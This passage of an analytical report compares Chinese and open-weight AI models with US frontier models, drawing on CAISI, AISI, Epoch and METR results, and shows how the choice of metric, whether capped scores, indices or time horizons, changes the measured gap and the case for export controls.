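| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% |
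| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |

CTF-Archive-Diamond is a set of 285 difficult hacking puzzles, and CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from a sample of them. PortBench is the non-public test in which models rewrite a program in another language. On the tests that involve long work with tools, CAISI gave every model the same software and budget, which was one million weighted tokens for the hacking puzzles and PortBench and half a million for SWE-bench Verified.

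CAISI then combined the results using a simpler version of the equation behind Epoch's index. This version works with individual tasks and gives each one a difficulty but not its own slope. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, each with a margin of error of just under 30 points. Every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro multiplies them by 10^(460/400), or about 14.

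Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 14 times the odds doesn't mean GPT-5.5 can solve 14 times as many tasks. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time. If DeepSeek's chance is 10%, GPT-5.5's should be 61%, and if DeepSeek's is 90%, GPT-5.5's should be over 99%.

The percentages in the table look closer than a factor of 14 suggests, partly because each benchmark mixes easy tasks with hard ones. Suppose DeepSeek has a 98% chance on half of a benchmark's tasks and a 2% chance on the other half, so it scores 50%. With 14 times the odds on every task, GPT-5.5 would score only 61%, because it would gain almost nothing on the easy half and still fail most of the hard half.

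CAISI converted points into months by fitting trend lines to the leading American and Chinese models, using results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

### Two months or eight?

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI's table helps explain both estimates, since V4 Pro was within three points of GPT-5.5 on the three mathematics contests but 34 points behind it on PortBench.

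The comparison with Opus 4.6 is even closer on a simple count of tests won. V4 Pro beat it on the three mathematics contests and FrontierScience, and lost on the other five tests. But CAISI's scale puts Opus 4.6 ahead by 199 points, which means its odds of solving a given task are about three times as high. The mathematics contests are nearly saturated, while V4 Pro's losses on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking puzzles were large.

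The estimated lag also depends on how CAISI weighted the tests. It gave the five domains equal weight and divided each domain's weight equally among its benchmarks. Of the nine tests, CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 each count for a fifth of the total because each is the only test in its domain, while PortBench counts for a tenth and each mathematics contest for a fifteenth. DeepSeek was furthest behind GPT-5.5 on CTF-Archive-Diamond, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, which together carry half the weight. Weighting the domains equally is reasonable, but a buyer who wanted a model mainly for mathematics could reasonably choose weights that gave a much shorter lag.

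A sceptic could also object that outsiders can't check results on undisclosed tests, and that CAISI is part of a government that wants to be ahead. CAISI says it fixed its set of benchmarks in advance and did not select them based on results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly.

Fixing the suite in advance is a good defence against the charge of picking favourable results, but it doesn't show that the suite is a fair sample of what people use AI for. An evaluator could still choose tests that suit its own side. Test secrecy explains only part of DeepSeek's low scores, because the hacking puzzles, which CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes as public, produced the largest difference in the table.

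The LessWrong analysis found that open-weight models were eight to ten months behind closed models on private benchmarks and four to six months behind on public ones. It covers 17 benchmarks, most of them divided into steps of five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach each step. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, and leaving out other countries' open-weight models barely changed the results.

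Its evidence is not fully independent of CAISI's, since both use ARC-AGI-2. The authors also warn that private testers often use outside companies to host Chinese models, and that faulty hosting could lower the scores. CAISI avoided that problem by running DeepSeek's model itself. Together, the two analyses make eight months a credible estimate for difficult tasks that developers haven't seen before. Two months is closer to the truth for the kinds of test that developers like to publish.

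### One model, two gaps

Even a single evaluator can find different gaps for the same model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI judged its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, then six months old, and its cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, then four months old. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would have meant a lag of at most two months. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

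The two evaluations' estimates of eight months and then six aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that the overall gap shrank. CAISI's published results for GLM-5.2 have no score for ARC-AGI-2, one of the tests on which DeepSeek V4 Pro did worst, and include a new hacking test called ExploitBench. CAISI also used a prompt from Z.ai on the mathematics contests. The prompt mostly told the model how to lay out its answer, but scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

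The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found two different gaps for GLM-5.2 in cyber security in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). The model matched Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks, a lag of four months. On a simulated attack on a company network, it matched only Opus 4.5, a lag of almost seven months. The simulation has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

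DeepSeek V4 Pro also lagged further on longer work. It was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the long simulation it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new. AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. If the cause is losing track of long plans, the lag would probably be larger in other long tasks too.

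AISI estimates a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. The newer estimates assume equal budgets in tokens, but equal budgets in dollars would favour the Chinese models. A full run of the simulation cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, a user could make about 70 with DeepSeek. The extra attempts would help on tasks where the user can easily check which one worked, but not if the model never got past a certain step.

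### How far behind was Kimi K3?

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. All three American models had come out in the previous seven weeks, so China seemed to have almost caught up.

The best-known independent ranking appeared to support this. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test scores, on a scale from 0 to 100. In July it used nine tests (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 57, behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score fell between those of Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old, and Fable 5, which was 37 days old. From those ages, scaling01 derived a gap of 1.2 to 1.6 months.

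But scaling01 considers the index a measure of everyday usefulness, because agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of its weight. The analyst prefers the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for general capability, and used results from Epoch and Moonshot to calculate a provisional ECI score of 155.5 for Kimi K3. That was just above the score of GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI released on 5 February, and below that of GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. The gap on this index was therefore 4.4 to 5.3 months.

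| Scale | How scores became months | Kimi K3's lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Neighbouring releases | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Trend lines | 2.9 |
| Provisional ECI | Neighbouring releases | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Provisional ECI | Trend lines | 6.1 |

On both indices, estimating the lag from trend lines gave a longer figure than estimating it from neighbouring releases. This could mean Kimi K3 was unusually good for a Chinese model of its date, or arrived during a pause between American releases. Only later Chinese models could show which. The choice of index affected the estimate more than the choice of method.

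The range of 4.4 to 5.3 months is also too narrow, because it leaves out the uncertainty in the provisional score, which had a 90% range of 153.9 to 158.2. In the scores that Epoch AI (2026) published in May, American models had reached the bottom of that range by December 2025 and the top in April 2026. The score's uncertainty alone allows a gap of about three to seven months.

The forward-looking gap was longer. To estimate it, scaling01 extended the Chinese trend line to 161, the estimated score of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which launched in April 2026. The line would reach that score in March 2027, 11 months after the launch. Moonshot's own trend, which is steeper, would reach it in December 2026, a gap of 8.6 months. From Kimi K3's release, the remaining wait was about eight months on the Chinese trend and five on Moonshot's.

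These forecasts depend on an estimated score for Mythos Preview, since Anthropic had published only a score on its own version of the index. They also assume that Chinese progress will continue at the same rate. But the direction of the result makes sense, because American models had improved quickly in early 2026 and Chinese developers had yet to match those gains.

Tests of cyber capability put Kimi K3 much further behind. In a preliminary joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but "significantly below" the best American models. It scored 32.2% at developing attacks on known software flaws, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In the simulated company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Its overall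 cyber score has a wide margin of error because it comes from one benchmark of 41 tasks.

One explanation is that Moonshot tuned the model to well-known tests. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls this "benchmaxxing" and sees signs of it in the model's brittleness. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, but others share the suspicion. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi says he thinks benchmarks overstate the model's practical performance, and notes that its provisional ECI score lies exactly on the existing Chinese trend.

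Tuning can't be the whole explanation, because Kimi K3 also did very well on a private test. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) describes AA-Briefcase, in which models read thousands of files and produce spreadsheets, presentations and other office documents. Kimi K3 came second with a rating of 1,543, between Fable 5 (1,574) and GPT-5.6 Sol (1,501). It was slow, taking nearly an hour per task, and cost more to run than Opus 4.8. Most plausibly, Kimi K3 really was close to the frontier in office work and some kinds of programming, and several months behind in advanced mathematics and hacking. On Epoch's FrontierMath problems, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

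### Averages over time

Most of these figures describe the day a Chinese model came out, when the backward-looking gap is at its smallest. The gap then grows by one day every day until a better Chinese model appears. A report published on release day will therefore usually show a smaller gap than one published a few weeks later, even if nothing has happened in between.

Averaging over time removes this effect. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model available and calculated how long it had been since the leading American model was no better than it. Chinese models were seven months behind on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. The largest gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier. The data end in December 2025, before the release of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

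Epoch did a similar calculation for open-weight models between January and May 2026 and found an average lag of four months. CAISI's eight-month figure comes from the same spring, and the two estimates differ partly because they define catching up differently. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch repeatedly drew random samples of the benchmark results and recalculated every score. It counted an open-weight model as caught up with a closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations.

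This rule counts comparisons that are too close to call in the follower's favor. If Epoch had fewer results for each model, its estimates would be less certain, more comparisons would be too close to call, and the measured lag would be shorter. Requiring the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher would have raised the average lag from four months to six.

Six months also fits better with the rest of Epoch's data. The open-weight models were eight ECI points behind on average, and Epoch found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a rise of eight points takes almost seven months. An open-weight model might plausibly equal a closed model released only four months earlier, but it is more likely to be six or seven months behind.

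Epoch warns that even the longer figure might be too small, because developers of open-weight models may tune them to public tests and the leading American companies don't always release their best models.

### The gap in December 2026

Moonshot began selling access to a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. The model scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at launch. Only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 all scored 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 in September, so the backward-looking gap on this index was less than two months.

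Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index between July and October. Kimi K3, which scored 57 in July, scored only 44 on the October version, according to Schock (2026), in *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle*. Someone who compared the new model's October score with K3's July score might wrongly think the new model was worse. The index is useful for comparing models at one time, but plotting July and October scores on the same chart would give the wrong number of months between the leading American and Chinese models.

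The small gap of October did not last. 佘 (2026) reported in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Artificial Analysis expected the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights to cut closed models' lead over open ones from 12 points to three. By 4 December, Kimi was again 11 or 12 points behind the best closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), probably because of new American models such as Fable 5.2 rather than any change in Kimi.

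*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), gives the most recent estimate of the gap in months. He used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index because its common scale allows comparisons over several years. On 3 December, Fable 5.2 led the index with 368, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model with 337. Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier, so the gap was about three months.

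The same comparison gives different lags for other dates. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights, but it would have been 52 days on 23 October, when customers could first use the model through Moonshot's service. The October date is more relevant to a company that only wants to use the model, while the date the weights came out is more relevant to someone worried about copies that nobody can recall.

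Raschka found that Kimi K3 lagged by 95 days when its weights came out, about twice the 37 to 49 days that scaling01 derived from the Intelligence Index. Some of the difference comes from the later starting date, and the rest comes from using a different scale.

Raschka compared open-weight models with closed ones, which only approximates a comparison of China with the United States. A better Chinese model would not appear in his figures if its developer kept the weights private. China also leads in open-weight models in his data. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind the frontier and about three months behind Kimi.

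Narrower tests from the same autumn gave longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October study that put Z.ai's GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, six to seven months behind. In September, open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet available for either study, so the current lags may be shorter.

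The best estimate of the American lead in December 2026 is therefore about three months on a broad index. The lead is probably closer to six months in areas where Chinese developers are weaker, such as hacking and spatial reasoning. Both estimates measure how long ago American models reached the level Chinese models have now, and they cover only models that people outside the companies can use.

Estimates of the lag are also poor guides to when the follower will catch up. Jamie Dborin, the founder of an AI company, used the shrinking lag on the Artificial Analysis index to predict that a frontier open-weight model would come out on 3 December 2026 (Dborin, in *Prediction*). On that day, Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind.

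### What a month is worth

A lag of a given number of months is a larger gap in capability when models are improving faster. Eight months of progress came to about nine points on Epoch's index when models were improving by 14 points a year. Models that did not use long reasoning improved by only six points a year, and at that rate eight months of progress would have come to four points.

Differences in points correspond roughly to differences in the length of task that models can do. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half its attempts. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. If that relationship still holds, a model eight months ahead can do tasks about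 3.6 times as long if progress follows the faster rate, and 1.7 times as long if it follows the slower one.

CAISI's results show the same thing when expressed as odds. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro came out a day apart in April 2026. If American models had been at DeepSeek's level eight months earlier, they had since gained 460 points, which multiplied their odds of solving a task by about 14, or about 1.4 each month. If they had gained points at half that rate, the same eight-month lag would have meant only about four times the odds.

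When progress speeds up, a country can fall further behind in ability while its lag in months stays the same or even shrinks a little. The reverse can happen when progress slows. A seven-month gap in 2024 and a seven-month gap in 2026 are different amounts of ability, and an official comparing them would need the rate of progress in each year to tell which was larger.

For some purposes, calendar time still matters most. AISI describes the lag in cyber capabilities as preparation time, in which defenders can repair their systems before attackers have an equally capable model that nobody can monitor or withdraw. Installing a software update across a hospital network takes about as long whether AI is improving quickly or slowly. But defenders need to know the forward-looking gap, and AISI measured the backward-looking one. It warns that its figure of four to seven months doesn't predict whether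 open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

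## Is the gap closing or widening?

Whether the American lead is growing also depends on the unit used to measure it. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the best Chinese model was 3 points behind the best American one on Epoch AI's index, which combines about forty benchmarks. The gap was 11 points in late April 2026 and 5 points in mid-July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3.

The equation behind the index can convert those capabilities into scores on a single test. The second row of the table shows the scores for an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2.

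| Gap between the best US and best Chinese models | January 2025 | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, in points | 3 | 11 | 5 |
| Invented benchmark, in percentage points | 14 | 9 | 2 |

Between January 2025 and April 2026, the gap more than tripled on the index and shrank by a third on the benchmark. By July, both models would have scored about 97% or more on the benchmark, leaving little room for a gap. The index gap in July was only two points wider than in January 2025, which could be chance, because some scores are uncertain by about three points either way.

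### Scores with a ceiling

In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) work out which kinds of metric show a gap closing. They compare two developers by effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better chips and methods. One developer triples its spending every year, while the other, which they call "meek", has a fixed budget. Each year, chips do 1.36 times as many operations per dollar for both developers, and better algorithms and data make each operation 2.8 times as productive. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.8-fold a year, and the other developer's grows 11.4-fold.

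In the paper, a metric is a function P that gives a model's performance from its effective compute. It has to be smooth, and it must never fall as compute rises. The second requirement is reasonable because a developer can discard a new model that turns out worse than the old one. A metric is "meek" if the gap between the two developers eventually vanishes:

P(bᵗ × C₀) − P(aᵗ × C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

C₀ is the effective compute both developers start with, t is the number of years, and a and b are their yearly growth factors, with b > a > 1. The gap must shrink toward zero over time for every such a and b and every C₀. The paper calls a metric that fails this condition "mighty". On a mighty metric, the gap may grow forever or settle at some size above zero.

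The first theorem is that every metric with an upper limit is meek, meaning that the gap between two developers eventually shrinks toward zero. A score that never falls and can't pass a limit has to level off. Both developers' scores follow the same curve, so they level off at the same value, though the slower developer gets there later.

Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. If both developers start with an error rate of 20% on some test, then after three years the big spender's model would be wrong 6.5% of the time and the fixed-budget model 10.8%, a gap of 4.3 points. The gap would fall to 2.1 points after ten years and 0.3 after 20.

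The lag in time would keep growing. The fixed-budget developer needs about 1.8 years to match each year of the big spender's progress, so it would be about 4.5 years behind after 10 years and 9 years behind after 20. The lag is the same on every metric, because a developer that reaches its rival's old level of effective compute also reaches the rival's old scores.

### Scores without a ceiling

The second theorem covers metrics with no upper limit. These are meek only if they grow more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute:

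P(C) / log log C → 0 as C → ∞

The theorem assumes that, after some point, the rate at which P rises with log log C either never falls or never rises. This rules out metrics that keep alternating between speeding up and slowing down.

Taking logarithms twice shows where this boundary comes from. The first logarithm turns exponential growth into a straight line, since log(aᵗ × C₀) = t × log a + log C₀. The two developers' lines have different slopes, so they move apart. In the long run their starting point hardly matters, and the ratio of the two logarithms approaches log b / log a, which is about 1.8 for the growth rates above. The second logarithm turns that ratio into a difference, so on a metric equal to log log C, the gap would settle at about 0.6.

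Very few metrics grow more slowly than log log C, where C is the amount of compute. Squaring C from 10²⁵ to 10⁵⁰ operations raises log log C by only 0.7. The square root of log log C has no upper limit and still lets the gap close, but it would be a strange way to measure AI. In practice, a metric without a ceiling will nearly always preserve a gap.

Many metrics with a ceiling can be restated as metrics without one. Engineers often describe reliability by its number of nines, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, but the number of nines has no limit, and it rises steadily with the logarithm of compute. In the example with a 20% error rate, the big spender's model makes about a fifth as many errors as its rival's after ten years and a thirtieth as many after 20. A customer would see the gap closing if they compared accuracy scores, but widening if they compared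 how often the models fail.

### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the best-known measure with no upper limit. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The model itself is usually several times faster.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group estimates it. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it mostly uses an expert's estimate. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as:

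log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a human t minutes. More capable models have a higher α, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

METR originally found that a model's 50% horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, was about five times its 80% horizon. At that ratio, a model with a 50% chance of completing one-hour tasks would have an 80% chance on 12-minute tasks, 36% on two-hour tasks and 23% on four-hour tasks. These are averages over tasks of the same length. METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

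The frontier horizon doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), or every 131 days if the trend starts in 2023. This growth soon made the measurements less reliable, because only 31 of the 228 tasks in that version took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. METR (2026) also found that fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

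In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues that adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The models did badly on the judgement tasks. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

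A longer horizon is clearly better, but it is hard to say how much better. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks lasting two to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI models. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects more broadly to treating minutes as a measure of capability. It lists horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. If minutes measured capability, this one upgrade would be a larger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined. The essay suggests that the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty, so steady progress by AI models looks exponential when METR measures it in human time. A model's horizon doubles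 with each rise of about six percentage points in the share of METR's tasks it completes. On this view, the straight line of Epoch's index and the steep curve of METR's chart show the same progress on different axes.

METR added no Chinese models to its public chart between November 2025 and May 2026, so the gap between American and Chinese horizons has to be estimated roughly from Epoch's index, counting every five points as a doubling of the horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored nearly the same on the index as the best American model of January 2025, and METR measured its horizon at one hour. If the January model's horizon was also one hour, R1's would have been about 40 minutes. By July 2026 the best American horizon would have been about 16 hours and Kimi K3's about eight. The gap would have grown from 20 minutes to eight hours while the gap on the invented benchmark fell from 14 points to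 two.

The conversion is crude, and puts Opus 4.6's horizon at only about half of what METR measured. But an error of that size would not reverse the direction.

### The same progress, counted in steps

A simple model of long tasks shows why success rates can converge while horizons diverge. Suppose a task has n steps, the AI gets each one wrong with probability ε, and a single mistake ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting that to 50% gives the horizon in steps:

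n = log(0.5) / log(1 − ε) ≈ 0.693 / ε

Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles the horizon. The table gives the results for two models, A and B, before and after both cut their error rates tenfold.

| | Error per step | Success on 100-step tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, before | 0.1% | 90.5% | 693 steps |
| B, before | 0.2% | 81.9% | 346 steps |
| A, after | 0.01% | 99.0% | 6,931 steps |
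| B, after | 0.02% | 98.0% | 3,465 steps |

The gap in success on 100-step tasks shrinks from 8.6 percentage points to one, while the gap in horizons grows from 347 steps to 3,466. A's horizon is still twice B's, so the two models would be as far apart as before on a logarithmic chart, the format often used for METR's results. Depending on the measure, somebody could truthfully report that B was catching up, falling behind or keeping pace.

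The gap in success rates can also widen if the tasks are long enough. On 5,000-step tasks, A succeeds 0.7% of the time before the improvement and B almost never does. Afterward, A succeeds 61% of the time and B 37%, so the gap grows from less than one percentage point to 24.

Real tasks don't fit the formula exactly, because AI models can correct some of their mistakes and some steps are much harder than others. If GPT-5 had the same small chance of error at every step, it would have succeeded about half the time on each task near its horizon, but METR found that it always succeeded on some and always failed on others. The formula helps explain why the two measures move in opposite directions, but it would be a poor way to predict a particular model's horizon.

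### How long is the long run?

The convergence theorems describe what happens eventually. If both developers start level, their gap on a metric with a ceiling has to grow before it can close, and it may grow for years.

Fogelson and colleagues use METR's original trend, in which horizons double every seven months, to illustrate how the answer can depend on the length of the tasks tested. They compare frontier models with those of a developer whose budget has stayed at GPT-4's level since March 2023. By their formula, the gap in success rates peaks at about ten percentage points around 2025 on four-minute tasks, at 34 points in late 2026 on one-hour tasks, and at 47 points in 2028 on four-hour tasks. In December 2026, the gap would therefore be closing on four-minute tasks but still widening on four-hour tasks. The dates are only illustrative, and recent horizons have grown faster than the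 formula assumes, so the real peaks may come earlier.

The argument also assumes that better methods reach every developer. If frontier companies keep some improvements secret, their rivals will catch up more slowly, but scores on metrics with a ceiling will still converge as long as some progress is shared. Distillation probably helps rivals catch up faster, because it lets them learn from the leader's models without knowing how the leader trained them.

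The leader may also be unable to keep increasing its spending so quickly. Investors will pay for exponential growth in compute only if revenue keeps up, and if it doesn't, the gap in compute could shrink too. A third theorem shows that if compute grows more slowly, as a power of time, metrics still divide into meek and mighty in the same way, but convergence takes longer.

China's AI budget is not fixed. If its effective compute grew as fast as America's, the United States would keep a constant multiple, such as its roughly sevenfold advantage in chips. Scores with a ceiling would still converge as both countries approached it. The gap on a metric that rises with the logarithm of compute would stay constant, as would the lag in months if growth were steady. Time horizons appear to rise with a power of compute, so the ratio between the two countries' horizons would stay the same while the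 difference in hours grew.

### Choosing a metric for the purpose

Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who both use AI to write code. The first has to check the code every few hours and wants it to be right each time. Once two models are nearly always right on tasks of that length, this engineer has little reason to pay for the better one. The second wants to hand over the longest possible task at an acceptable risk of failure, and so keeps benefiting from more capable models. Success rate at a fixed task length is therefore a suitable measure for the first engineer, while time horizon suits the second.

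Some dangerous capabilities are like the first engineer's task, because most of the harm becomes possible once a model passes a certain threshold. The paper's examples include reproducing a known software flaw and guiding a novice through a key step in making a weapon. A government worried about these capabilities needs to know when a rival, or anyone else, will cross the threshold. How far the leader is above it matters much less.

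For work whose value grows with its length, such as a large software project, the horizon is more informative. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a model that can do tasks twice as long might be worth about twice as much. But horizons measured on tidy tasks may not hold for office work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons inferred from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google reported for their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. An eight-hour lead on METR's tasks could therefore be worth much less than eight hours of useful work.

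In a contest, the prize depends on rank. If a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest, a lead of a tenth of a point wins the whole contract. The paper's framework can't represent this directly, because the prize depends on both models' scores and a small improvement can change who wins it. Where luck affects the result, a tiny lead only slightly improves the chance of winning, so a win rate or an Elo-style rating is a better measure.

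In chess, the measured gap between engines depends on the opponent. An engine on a cheap smartphone can now beat a world champion, so by win rate against people, small engines have caught up with large ones. When engines play each other, the stronger one may still have an advantage. Even that advantage can disappear among the best engines, which would draw endlessly from the normal starting position, so organisers of computer tournaments use unbalanced positions to separate them.

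Hacking involves both a threshold and a contest. A model either can or can't find a particular flaw, but an attacker also has to find it before the defender repairs it. If two countries both have models good enough to find the flaw, the faster country still has an advantage.

### What this means for export controls

Export controls on chips slow the growth of a rival's effective compute. Suppose a dangerous capability requires 1,000 times the rival's current effective compute. At the big spender's growth rate of 11.4-fold a year, the rival would reach that level in 2.8 years. If controls held its growth to 3.8-fold a year, it would take 5.2 years. If they also cut the rival off from all improvement in chips, leaving only better algorithms and data, it would take 6.7 years. The controls would delay the rival by between two and four years, but they would not prevent it from gaining the capability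 unless its progress stopped completely.

Defenders could use that delay to prepare. But Fogelson and colleagues expect many small developers to eventually reach the threshold for some dangerous capabilities, and controls on a single country would do less about that.

Controls can hold a rival back for much longer on work whose value grows with task length. Suppose two countries start with one-hour horizons, and the leader's doubles every seven months. If the rival's effective compute grows 3.8-fold a year instead of 11.4-fold, its horizon would double about every 13 months. After three and a half years, the leader's horizon would be 64 hours and the rival's about ten. Both the difference and the ratio would keep growing as long as the controls held and the leader kept increasing its spending.

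If what matters is who ranks first, the controls would help for as long as they kept the leader's model better by enough to decide the result.

A shrinking gap on a benchmark is weak evidence that export controls have failed. Scores on a test with a maximum would eventually converge even if the controls held the rival's yearly compute growth to a third of the leader's.

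## Do national indices and adoption figures do better?

Model scores and chip counts leave out much of what could make a country strong in AI, such as its researchers, start-ups and companies that use the technology. National indices try to combine all of these. *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (刘, 2026) reports that an index from the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, a government body, gave the United States 78.44 points and China 60.49. Stanford University's index gave the United States almost the same score, 78.6, but China only 36.95, according to NDTV's *India Ranks 3rd In AI Competitiveness After US And China*. The American lead was about 18 points on the Chinese index and 42 on Stanford's.

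### How to build an index

A composite index is a single score made by weighting and adding several indicators. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, explain how Stanford does this for 36 countries. They chose 42 indicators, from patents to internet speed, and sorted them into eight groups called pillars. To put dollars, patents and megabits on one scale, they used a formula that gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 100:

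score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

In 2023, American AI companies received $67.22 billion in private investment, the most of any country, so the United States scored 100. China received $7.76 billion, which would have given it a score of about 12, assuming the lowest country received close to nothing. China scored about 25 on notable AI models because it had 15 and the United States had 61. China had nearly three times as many patents as the United States, so it scored 100 on patents and the United States scored a little over 33.

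Each indicator then counts according to its weight. Research and development made up 28.6% of the total, the economy 22.9%, infrastructure 17.1%, and policy and governance 11.4%. Responsible AI, education and public opinion had 5.7% each, and diversity had 2.9%. Private investment was about 16% of the economy pillar, or 3.6% of the whole index. America's 88-point lead on that indicator added 3.2 points to its overall lead, while China's lead in patents subtracted about 2.2. Overall, the United States scored 70.06 points and China 40.17.

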